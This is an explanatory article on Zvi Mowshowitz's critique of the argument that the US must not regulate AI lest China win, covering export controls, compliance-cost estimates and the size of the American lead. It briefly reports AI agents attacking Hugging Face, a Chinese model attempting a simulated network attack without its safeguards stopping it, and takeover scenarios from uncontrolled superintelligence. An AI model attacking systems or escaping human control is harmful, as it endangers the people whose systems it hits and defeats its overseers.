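# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of the US–China AI race argument

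## The argument that America must beat China, and who makes it

The race argument is the claim that the United States must not regulate or slow artificial intelligence, because China would then get ahead. American executives, investors and officials have used it since about 2017 to oppose proposals ranging from limits on facial recognition to safety tests for the most capable AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer based in New York and one of the argument's most stubborn critics, has been answering it since early 2023.

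Mowshowitz's newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, usually carries five posts a week, including a long round-up of AI news with his comments, and he now considers himself a journalist. He was new to the subject when he first encountered the race argument. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Mowshowitz defended the letter in *On the FLI Open Letter*, less than two months after he began writing about AI. He answered opponents including the economist Tyler Cowen, who had warned about losing to China.

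The objection came up so often that Mowshowitz gave it its own section in his weekly posts. *AI #3*, from early 2023, has only a passing remark that Chinese developers will have large censorship problems. *AI #8*, from April, has a section headed "People Are Worried About China", in which he wrote that he was not very worried about China itself, but was worried about people who used it as a bogeyman against any caution. The heading in *AI #27*, from August, was "China". In *AI #196*, of 26 November 2026, it is "But China", shorthand for the objection.

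His impatience comes from where he expects the race to lead. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and Mowshowitz thinks that if companies build it with present methods, humanity will probably lose control of the future or die out. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, a May 2025 post, he argued that everyone would die, or at least people would lose control, if the builders had not solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do and want what its makers intend. The outcome would be the same if they had solved it but chose the wrong aims. If they made the system obey whoever was using it and handed out copies, people would at best lose control gradually, because, as he had argued in *AI #8*, competition would push them to set AIs loose with various agendas. He has recently sounded slightly less grim, giving thanks in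 *AI #196* that we are not dead yet, "nor do we yet seem doomed".

Mowshowitz also wants America to lead. In the May 2025 post he says he wants it ahead in frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and he spends most of the post on how to keep that lead. He cares most about compute, the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. The United States restricts China's supply through export controls, which limit the chips and chip-making tools that companies may sell abroad, and Mowshowitz wants those controls strict and enforced. He owns shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and said so while attacking the company's campaign to sell more freely.

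### The premises

Written out as a chain, the race argument looks like this:

1. AI will decide which nations hold power.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. Safety rules slow American developers down.
4. China will not slow down, whatever America does.
5. Therefore the United States should have no safety rules for AI.

Mowshowitz accepts that AI will decide national power, but only if superintelligence arrives soon. In that case, he thinks the way it arrives will determine the whole future. He noted in May 2025 that the major laboratories expected human-level AI within Trump's second term and superintelligence not long after. If superintelligence does not arrive soon, he thinks AI will be a far more ordinary technology, in which a country would still like to lead but the stakes would not be existential.

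He agrees only in part that China is close behind. In the same post he put OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the top three places, with the Chinese many months behind. The scare then was over R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 was an open-weight model, meaning DeepSeek had published its trained parameters for anyone to run or alter. Mowshowitz called it a great achievement, but one that was four to six months behind even at its best moment. He saw it as the work of a fast follower, a developer that stays near the leader by copying what already works. He attributed the panic largely to accidents of presentation. People misread R1's training cost, DeepSeek's app showed the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI kept its best models behind a paywall. He compared the mood to the "missile gap", the Soviet lead in missiles that John F. Kennedy campaigned on and that turned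 out not to exist. In *AI #143*, in late 2025, he still used the heading "Paper Tigers" for Chinese models that perform worse than their benchmark scores suggest.

The lead has looked less comfortable since. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Aqib Zakaria said on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Kimi and Xi* that America had been pulling further ahead in the preceding months, but that everyone in American AI was now a little bit afraid. In June, Jie Tang, cofounder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, had told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* said he might be off by a few months. So the lag is still a matter of months, and whether that counts as "close" depends on what the race is for. A few months could decide a race to superintelligence but would matter much less in a contest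 for customers.

Mowshowitz mostly denies that safety rules slow America down. He argued that rules need not slow AI in any way that matters, and that at present levels of effort, more work on alignment and security would speed up its use, since nobody relies on a system they cannot trust. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly argued in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) that the effect is so small that even its direction is uncertain. Mowshowitz grants that heavy European-style regulation would threaten the American lead. His denial also applies to present conditions, and he would like to see enough investment in safety that any further gains would start to slow AI down.

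Since 2023, Mowshowitz has rejected the claim that China will not slow down. According to the host's notes for *Should we halt progress in AI?*, a Futurati Podcast episode recorded that year, he thinks China has no need to race and would gain if everyone stopped.

Mowshowitz insisted in the May 2025 post that people did hold the argument's conclusion, bald as it sounds. Members of the House were then trying to stop states and cities from enforcing any AI law for ten years, without putting anything in its place. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, wanted to extend to AI Trump's promise to repeal ten regulations for every new one, which amounted to having no AI rules because hardly any existed. Others in the same camp ask for less. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, has complained of uncoordinated state laws, an objection that leaves room for a federal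 one. The White House has also changed its position. Alarmed by what Mythos could do in a cyberattack, it created what ChinaTalk, in July 2026, presented as a licensing system in all but name, with approval before release.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on a fifth, often unstated, that the country that builds superintelligence will control it. Mowshowitz rejects this premise. He wrote that if America wins by going ahead as fast as possible, then "The AIs win the future."

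### What "winning" means

People in this debate use "winning" to mean three different things. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation by Transformer, a publication that covers AI and politics, includes examples of each.

Some people who say America must beat China mean that it must reach superintelligence first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the free world's survival was at stake. Similar ideas became popular in Biden's Washington: advanced AI was near, it would come suddenly, and whoever had it first would keep a lasting dominance. Mowshowitz means this too. Defence contractors mean military advantage. Alexandr Wang, when he was chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting fastest wins. Sacks meant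 share of the world market. In his view, America would have won when the world ran on American technology.

The right policy depends on what beating China means, and chips are the clearest example. If the race is for superintelligence, an advanced chip that ends up in China helps America's rival, but if it is for market share, selling China the same chip brings in revenue and keeps a customer.

Because all three share a word, a writer can give evidence for one and draw conclusions about another. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu wrote in *The New York Times* that China was level or ahead at the AI frontier, that whoever spreads a technology fastest wins, and that Chinese shopping and social media apps were among the most downloaded in the world. Sacks quoted the article to argue against the AI diffusion rule. This Biden-era rule sorted countries into tiers for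 buying advanced AI chips, and the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. Mowshowitz answered that Temu, one of the shopping apps, sold less than a tenth as much as Amazon, and that competition in apps was very different from AI.

Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that if AI resembles electricity or the motor car, there is no finish line, because a country that falls behind can steal the technology and catch up. A finish line makes sense if AI at some point improves itself so fast that nobody can follow, but then its makers have no time to find and fix its faults, and alignment becomes urgent. He complains that many people treat AI as just another technology when someone raises alignment, and as a race that America must win when someone proposes to slow down. This objection only partly applies to winning in the military sense. Alexander allows that an ordinary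 technology might tip the balance of a badly timed war, and a defence planner can worry about that without believing in superintelligence.

China has openly joined the contest for markets. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave a major speech on making China the world's top AI provider. Sebastian Mallaby, on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*, likened the plan to Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. There is much less sign of a state-led sprint to superintelligence. As Transformer points out, China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention superintelligence.

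### How the argument reached Washington

According to Transformer, Americans began to fear losing an AI race in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon began using this fear to their advantage. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities). He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he said that restricting work in areas such as facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors.

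Under Biden, the argument served mainly to justify restrictions on China. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Schmidt, called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment, and in October 2022 the administration imposed sweeping export controls. Jason Matheny, one of the people whose work led to the export controls, had earlier studied risks to human survival at Oxford.

Investors and companies used the same fear to argue against safety rules at home. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". In 2024 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The website included the claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The day after he attended Trump's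 inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, and Sacks cited R1 as proof that Trump was right to revoke it. When the administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI submitted a document that mentions China more than thirty times and uses it to justify every request, including looser copyright rules on training data. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates who favour the industry's agenda.

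Transformer acknowledges that some of these people fully believe the argument, and several of the officials who shaped the export controls had no product to sell. Mowshowitz says he understands people who put beating China above keeping human control of the future, but he thinks they are wrong. Transformer has a position in the dispute too, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded think tanks that shaped Biden's chip policy. It gives good evidence about who gains from the race argument, but that evidence can't settle whether the premises are true, because a lobbyist may still be right about China.

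Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, explain how such a belief can reinforce itself. People use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite both as proof of the race. They compared reactions to the Nvidia chips on which DeepSeek trained R1. American officials concluded that the export controls were leaking and should be tightened, while Chinese state media concluded that the American blockade had failed.

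Export controls are a product of this same history, and Mowshowitz supports them. He wrote in May 2025 that if America puts winning the race first, it should at least try to win. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that this was the opposite of what would promote international cooperation, and asked why anyone who fears the race should stop their opponents from harming their own cause. Another commenter, orthonormal, replied that the advice was conditional, because Mowshowitz thinks nobody should build superintelligence soon and was showing people who disagree that their own goal calls for chip controls. That is a fair reading of most of the post, but Mowshowitz also says there, speaking for himself, that he strongly wants America to be in the lead when it reaches superintelligence.

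## Why he says the race does not justify dropping safety measures

Mowshowitz wants to keep safety measures during a race with China mainly because he thinks a country that builds superintelligence recklessly gains nothing by getting there first. For readers who disagree, he argues that the proposed safety rules would impose little burden and would help American AI spread, and that the American lead is big enough to withstand whatever burden they do impose.

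### "The AIs win the future"

Mowshowitz's claim that the AIs would win a flat-out race covers three cases: a superintelligence that its builders failed to align, one aligned to the wrong aims, and one that obeys whoever holds a copy. Better alignment research would solve only the first problem. Governments would have to decide who chooses the aims and what people may do with their copies. Mowshowitz favours deregulation in much of the economy but makes an exception for AI. He argues that leaving people alone has tended to work out well for humans because they were the most capable minds on the planet. Among much more capable AIs, humans would be uncompetitive, and he calls a hands-off policy in those conditions anarchism.

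In the May 2025 post, Mowshowitz says he has no space to argue that the danger is real, and that it should be obvious that building smarter minds that anyone can copy is unsafe. David Sacks does not find it obvious. In a statement to Axios for *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, he attributed the demand for controls to hysteria, fear and companies seeking rules that suit them. They disagree less about timing. Mowshowitz notes that Sacks, too, expects human-level AI within Trump's second term.

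Mowshowitz wants America to have a lead over China in AI, but he does not think this justifies dropping safety measures. A superintelligence that nobody can control is just as deadly if Americans build it. Even if China is going to build one anyway, a lead helps only if the country that holds it uses some of it to get alignment right.

### Trust and the ten-year moratorium

Mowshowitz thinks that having no rules would slow AI's spread through the economy and the armed forces more than sensible rules would, because people will not rely on AI they cannot trust. The systems have to be trustworthy, and users need a way to know that they are. Companies also have to protect their technology from theft to keep a lead.

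He also doubts that AI would escape legal constraints if no AI law were passed. He expects courts to apply older laws not written with AI in mind, with the worst results where AI could be most valuable. He also expects a backlash. Americans already dislike AI in a way that the Chinese do not, and if legislators pass nothing sensible now, he expects them to rush a law through after an accident.

His example of the opposite approach was the ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws, which House Republicans had put in the 2025 budget bill. As he read it, the moratorium would have blocked even a state law against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. He saw little prospect of a federal replacement because Congress struggles to pass laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, so the race argument in its most extreme form had almost no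 support there when it came to a vote.

Mowshowitz says companies don't provide enough safety without a law, even if it helps to sell AI. He says America massively underinvests in reliability, alignment and security, even from a purely practical point of view. He does not explain why, beyond a general remark that markets handle shared problems badly. One plausible reason is that each company pays for its own safety work, while a disaster at any one of them would reduce public trust in all of them.

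Some safety measures also drive customers away. In July 2026 Sacks shared reports that Kimi K3, the new Chinese model, had done a defensive security task that two American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused. He concluded that American models should be willing to do anything Kimi K3 can do. Mowshowitz replied in *On Kimi K3* (2026) that a filter that must not let any dangerous request through will also block some harmless ones, though he agreed that Anthropic should reduce the number. He also thought the strongest American models were dangerous in a way that K3 was not, because Claude Mythos could assemble a whole attack and run it alone, at scale. He estimated a 10% chance that people would regret the release of K3's weights, and about a 2% chance that the release would prove a rather serious mistake.

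That is a reasonable defence of the filters, but it differs from his 2025 argument. Here he accepts that safety measures lose American companies some business, and he thinks the loss is worth it.

### What the rules would cost

In the 2025 post, Mowshowitz said that most of the proposed rules concerned transparency, often only towards the government, and a public capacity to test models. He complained that opponents treat every bill like the heavy European-style regulation he does fear, and that they often misdescribe what the bill contains.

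Mowshowitz did not estimate what safety measures would cost, but Scott Alexander did in his November 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay. Alexander looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, which all focus on the same few demands. The largest AI companies would have to publish a safety policy and the document that sets out what their models may and may not do, and they could not retaliate against whistleblowers. They would also have to test whether a model could hack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons, and tell the government if it could.

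Alexander based his estimate on METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already run such tests. He guessed that they spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and allowed $25 million for a big company because it pays higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1% to that. People who work at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he expected to be the next demands.

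He compared this with America's advantage in computing power, which is about ten times China's. If training costs 2% more, the same money buys a model about 9.8 times the size of China's best instead of ten times. Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount of time, a 2% higher cost sets America back three to six days. By comparison, selling advanced chips to China could cut the compute advantage to 1.7 times.

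The conclusion holds even if these guesses are fairly far off. Alexander considers what would happen if the true cost were 10% and ten such measures were adopted. Together they would double the cost of training and halve the advantage, which on the same conversion is a loss of roughly four to seven months. He says chip exports would still matter far more. He also accepts that safety rules might one day be strong enough to slow America substantially. His estimate excludes laws such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to check it every year for discrimination. He thinks such laws could do real harm because they burden many small users rather than a few rich developers.

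Rohit Krishnan, who writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that Alexander had measured the wrong thing. He agrees with most of the essay but does not believe that any organisation can keep safety work separate from the rest of its work. Staff have to coordinate with the evaluators, so the company tries out new ideas more slowly. His example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but which he thinks strains the business by far more than that. He adds that rules tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 2001 attacks.

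The Facebook example shows that a department's share of the payroll is a poor guide to its effect, but Krishnan doesn't estimate how big that effect is. He grants that the lawyers presumably prevent enough trouble to be worth having. Alexander meant his 1% figure to include delay, but he based it on conversations and doesn't show how he calculated it. So neither writer has measured how much time is lost, which matters most.

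Krishnan thinks that whether safety rules would make America lose the race depends on the rule and on how AI develops. He thinks most current proposals would not turn America into "the Brussels of AI", and that a lot of safety work is ordinary engineering. He split five uncertainties, including how fast AI takes off and how soon China catches up, into four levels each, which gives 1,024 possible worlds. Alexander's argument holds in only some of them. It is weakest if AI starts to improve itself, China is close behind and the rules do slow America down, because then every month matters.

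Mowshowitz's fears are also most urgent if AI is improving itself from month to month. A delay would then set a racer back the most, and there would be the least time to find out whether anyone can control the result. Better estimates of compliance costs would not settle whether Washington should worry more about falling behind or about building AI that no one can control.

### How large the lead is

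How long America could delay without falling behind depends on how far ahead it is. In 2025 Mowshowitz put the lead at many months, even after DeepSeek's R1. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 reopened the question of how large the lead was. The next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see, in tests by Arena, a company that evaluates AI models. K3 also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking, and it cost 40% less.

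Sacks, who had by then given up the title of AI czar but still advised the White House, called this concerning. According to Axios, he complained that America was hampering itself with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, adding that the rest of the world would not follow America's rules.

Mowshowitz saw a recurring pattern in which a Chinese model comes out, someone cites an impressive benchmark, and people conclude that the US has lost its lead. He listed ten occasions between R1 and K3 that could have set off the same panic. The pattern is partly due to release timing, because a Chinese lab appears to fall further behind each day until it releases something, and then appears to catch up overnight.

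He put K3 at least four months behind the best American models, with a median guess of six. It was still solidly weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. Its preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. He also believed that Moonshot had trained K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, a practice called distillation, and that K3 would do worse in real work than in tests.

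Mowshowitz conceded that the gap was the smallest yet, but that depends on which of his estimates for R1 is used. In *On Kimi K3* he put R1 roughly eight months behind, up from four to six months in his earlier post. The lead has shrunk by about a quarter if the newer estimate is right, but if theSolder estimate is right, K3 came no closer than R1 had. He argues that "the months are denser now", meaning that AI advances further each month, so a shorter lead may cover as much ground as before.

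A week after K3's release, the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published their tests of its hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%. Top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, whereas the best models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

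These results count against the Axios headline, but they cover only hacking, and UK AISI and CAISI did not give an overall gap in months. K3 may be weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Mowshowitz was interested in the idea that a model trained on Fable's answers learns little about cyberattacks because Fable refuses to help with them. According to The Decoder, UK AISI had put open-weight models four to seven months behind on narrow hacking tasks before K3, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

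On broader measures, the gap is three to eight months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that the American centre had tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, in April and found it about eight months behind overall. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

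In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models take to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, which is the most recent figure and the lowest. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind.

The measured gap depends heavily on the test, though. When K3.1 Pro came out, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Within days, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that index with a harder one, in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the score. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on it and K3.1 Pro scored 46. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader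 grew from 3 points to 12. The firm also changed the mix of subjects, so the private tests may not explain all of the change, but the result fits Mowshowitz's suspicion that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of Chinese models.

A three-month lead can easily absorb Alexander's three to six days, but a longer delay could use up much more of it. The White House's nominally voluntary review of new models, to which Moonshot did not submit K3, takes 30 days, about a third of a 93-day lead. In a race to superintelligence the real loss is probably smaller, since a company can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one. Sacks's argument is stronger in a contest for customers, who have to wait the full month.

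Mowshowitz thinks that even a long American delay would not soon put China ahead, because China's leaders have chosen to let American laboratories go first and to follow efficiently. He says that switching to leading would be difficult and expensive, and would take a while even if America paused completely. Krishnan is less sure that China will remain a follower. He points out that DeepSeek's founder has said he believes in superintelligence, and that the Communist Party has an extraordinary record of moving money quickly towards whatever it considers strategic.

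### Whom the argument persuades

Someone who believes that superintelligence could escape human control doesn't need to be persuaded that safety rules are a small burden. Someone who doubts it may still accept rules that cause only a few days' delay. But Sacks thinks that the danger is slight and the burden heavy, so he has no reason to accept any part of the case for the rules. Lower estimates of the burden would answer only half of his objection.

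Mowshowitz also wants America to invest more in safety, until going safer starts to mean going slower. He says that safety beyond that point no longer helps America win. Alexander's 2% would no longer describe the policy either. Critics who suspect that small rules are a first step towards larger ones are right about what he hopes for, even if they are wrong about the bills of 2025. Only the danger of AI could justify the slower policy, and he asked for it in a post that left out, for lack of space, the arguments that the danger is real.

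## What winning would mean: his disputes with Sacks, Nvidia and Amodei

In 2025 the White House judged who was winning the AI race by the share of the world's AI that ran on American chips, models and applications. Sriram Krishnan, a technology executive and investor who advised on AI under David Sacks, told a conference that September that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He wanted that share for national security as well as for the economy. He suggested measuring it by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, although Axios pointed out that this would be hard to do for Chinese systems.

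Mowshowitz had rejected this measure four months earlier. He sees the race as a race to superintelligence and thinks it should be measured by who has the compute.

### Selling chips to hold back Huawei

Krishnan's best argument concerned Huawei, which makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. When a Chinese company buys from Nvidia, Huawei loses revenue that it could have spent on developing better chips, so American sales slow its progress. On this view, banning those sales would leave the Chinese market to Huawei and give it more money when it starts to compete abroad. Beijing had just told China's big technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and Axios suggested that Chinese leaders might have accepted the same reasoning. But the order also exposed a weakness in the plan to keep China dependent on American chips, since Beijing can forbid companies to buy them.

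Mowshowitz thinks this argument rests on a confusion between making chips and having them. He wrote in May 2025 that America's lead in chip-making matters because it lets America have the chips itself. If America sells them to China to keep it from learning to make its own, China immediately gets the computing power that the export controls are meant to deny it. He accepted that taking customers from Chinese chip-makers would help Nvidia stay ahead of them, but asked what use that lead was if America had to give away its benefits to keep it.

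He also doubted that the sales would make much difference to Huawei or Nvidia. Chinese demand for AI chips greatly exceeds supply, so Chinese makers can sell whatever they produce, and Beijing already pushes chip production as hard as it dares. Nvidia can find Western buyers for every chip it makes, including the weakened ones it designs for China. If any were left over, Mowshowitz would want the US government to buy them for universities and start-ups. That proposal would benefit Nvidia, whose shares he owns, though most of his recommendations are the opposite of what the company asks for.

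Figures in a 2026 Anthropic policy paper support him on Huawei. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A company that small cannot fill the Chinese market, so Nvidia's sales there mostly add to China's compute and replace few Huawei chips. Anthropic campaigns for export controls and had reason to pick a striking number. The forecast also covers only two years, and Krishnan's argument could still be right over ten. But Sacks expects human-level AI within Trump's second term, and on that timetable America would strengthen China in the decisive years in order to weaken Huawei afterwards.

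Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, criticized the policy at the same conference. He said that American chips, even older ones, help Chinese companies improve models that compete with American ones, so the policy works against the White House's own goal of getting the world to use American AI.

Market share is worth most when customers find it hard to leave. Mowshowitz says AI has remarkably little of this lock-in, because users can switch whenever a better model appears and don't have to match the model to the chips they own. His argument is stronger for models than for chips. Programmers have spent nearly two decades writing software with CUDA, Nvidia's own set of tools, and moving that software to another company's chips takes effort. He predicts that AI will make these moves easier too, which is plausible now that it writes so much code.

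He does want American technology, especially software, to be used as widely as possible. He thinks market share becomes a sensible goal if superintelligence is a long way off, though even then the country with more compute would be more likely to have better products to sell.

### The diffusion rule and its replacement

In its last days, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which restricted who could buy the chips. The closest allies, in Tier 1, could buy them almost freely. Most other countries, in Tier 2, could buy a limited number, and China and other adversaries could buy none. Sacks complained that the rule was almost 200 pages long and made it harder for even close partners to adopt American technology.

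Mowshowitz agreed with some of this. He thought countries such as Mexico, Poland and Portugal probably belonged in Tier 1, and he would have accepted moving up all remaining NATO members or creating an intermediate tier with slightly stricter supervision. He was also open to a simpler rule, as long as America could enforce it and it stopped Chinese companies from buying or accessing the chips in large quantities.

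He objected to the administration's intended customers. Officials talked about a broad group of partners, he wrote, but the actual plans always seemed to involve the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Malaysia. He said that buyers in Malaysia were already diverting chips to China, and he expected the same from Gulf states with close Chinese ties. Even if those governments stayed loyal, he argued, they would use their new importance to extract concessions from Washington, and terrorists might obtain the computing power. He also considered these countries small markets and said that an administration that cared about market share would court Europe, Japan, South Korea and Australia. He thought the Trump administration's tariffs were driving such allies away.

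Mowshowitz distinguishes between selling foreigners the use of American models and putting American chips in their countries, both of which the phrase "American AI stack" covers. A Saudi company can use an American model that runs in Texas, so America gets the customer and keeps the chips. The main reason to build the data centre in Saudi Arabia is that America lacks the electricity or the permits, and Mowshowitz would rather fix that at home. But part of his remedy, more support for nuclear power, would take longer to deliver electricity than the Gulf states would. A commenter, ErickBall, replied that if superintelligence is eight years away or less, practically none of the data centres that matter will run on new American reactors.

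Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu wrote in the *New York Times* that Chinese technology had improved despite the controls because entrepreneurs had found ways to do more with less. They said America should learn from China and share more of its AI technology and research. They repeated a joke from a lunch in China that America should also sanction the Chinese men's football team to make it better, and Mowshowitz responded by asking whether America should break the players' legs too.

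Mowshowitz argues that Chinese companies' progress under the controls is not evidence that the controls help them, because he thinks they would have done better with all the chips they wanted. He also argues that publishing a model gives away a leading developer's advantage but loses little for a developer who is behind. He is less fair when he treats the article as a call to abandon the advantage in compute. The passage he quotes proposes sharing technology and research, which a government could do while still restricting chips.

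The administration continued to loosen the controls. In 2025 it took a share of the revenue in return for letting Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier limits. Axios noted that this was an odd way to help American companies build faster, since it took cash from them. In December 2025 the administration decided to allow sales of the H200, which is much more powerful. Mowshowitz called the decision unwise. He wrote that large-scale sales would let China fill a substantial part of its compute shortage and help it catch up in the race to human-level AI, which would put everyone at greater risk. He wanted opponents to do what they could to stop it.

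Washington tightened part of its chip controls again in November 2026, with a rule on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China without having to import them. In a policy paper reported by The Decoder, Anthropic named such access, along with chip smuggling, as one reason these laboratories have stayed close to the frontier. Mowshowitz had asked in 2025 for a rule that covered access as well as purchases. The new rule came eighteen months after Washington rescinded the diffusion rule.

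Nvidia still wants to sell to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before Congress at the start of December 2026. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) relayed reports that Huang had mostly said he did not know or could not recall, and accused him of keeping an "adversarial stance towards the United States". This accusation is about Huang's loyalty and adds nothing to Mowshowitz's case against the sales. He answers Nvidia's commercial argument as he did in 2025, by saying that the company can sell its whole output without China.

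### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Amodei is a harder opponent for Mowshowitz, because they agree about chips and both think AI could escape human control. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei included tyranny among the dangers he expects from AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but an autocrat with powerful AI would not need them. Amodei fears China's government most and has called it "currently autocratic". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes that phrase in an attack on his reasoning.

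He therefore wanted America not to sell China advanced chips, chip-making tools or data centres. He compared the argument about spreading the American stack to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. He wrote that democracies should use AI to defend themselves, but never for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because others would go ahead regardless, though he saw a way to slow it slightly.

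In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz fully endorsed Amodei's passage on chips but disagreed with much of what surrounded it. He thought an aggressively adversarial framing would not lead to good outcomes, and pointed out that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others was presumably the United States. He also doubted that a democratic lead would preserve democracy, because governments have needed citizens to work, fight and come up with ideas, and will need them much less once AI can do these things. He complained that Amodei described a danger to everyone alive but did not even propose building the means to slow down later.

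Anthropic's policy paper built a programme on the same outlook, arguing that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules for AI, that compute is the most important ingredient of frontier models, and that America's main task is to avoid squandering its advantage. It contrasts a 2028 in which America has a commanding lead with one in which China is level. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objected to the 2028 deadline because Amodei had warned in January 2025 that the decisive technology would arrive in 2026 or 2027. This objection applies less to Mowshowitz, who in January 2026 put the chance of Amodei's kind of AI arriving by the end of 2027 below 10%. But his case for the controls is also strongest if the decisive years are near.

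By September Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

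Amodei argued that democracies could slow down alone only by the length of their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects might pull ahead. He argued that those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided disaster, they could "militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticises this passage in *The Race to What?*.

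This limit allows less time than Amodei wanted. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment research, but most estimates put the American lead at three to eight months. By his own rule, America can get the time he wants only if it lengthens its lead or China slows down too. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still supported both export controls and coordination with China, and still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

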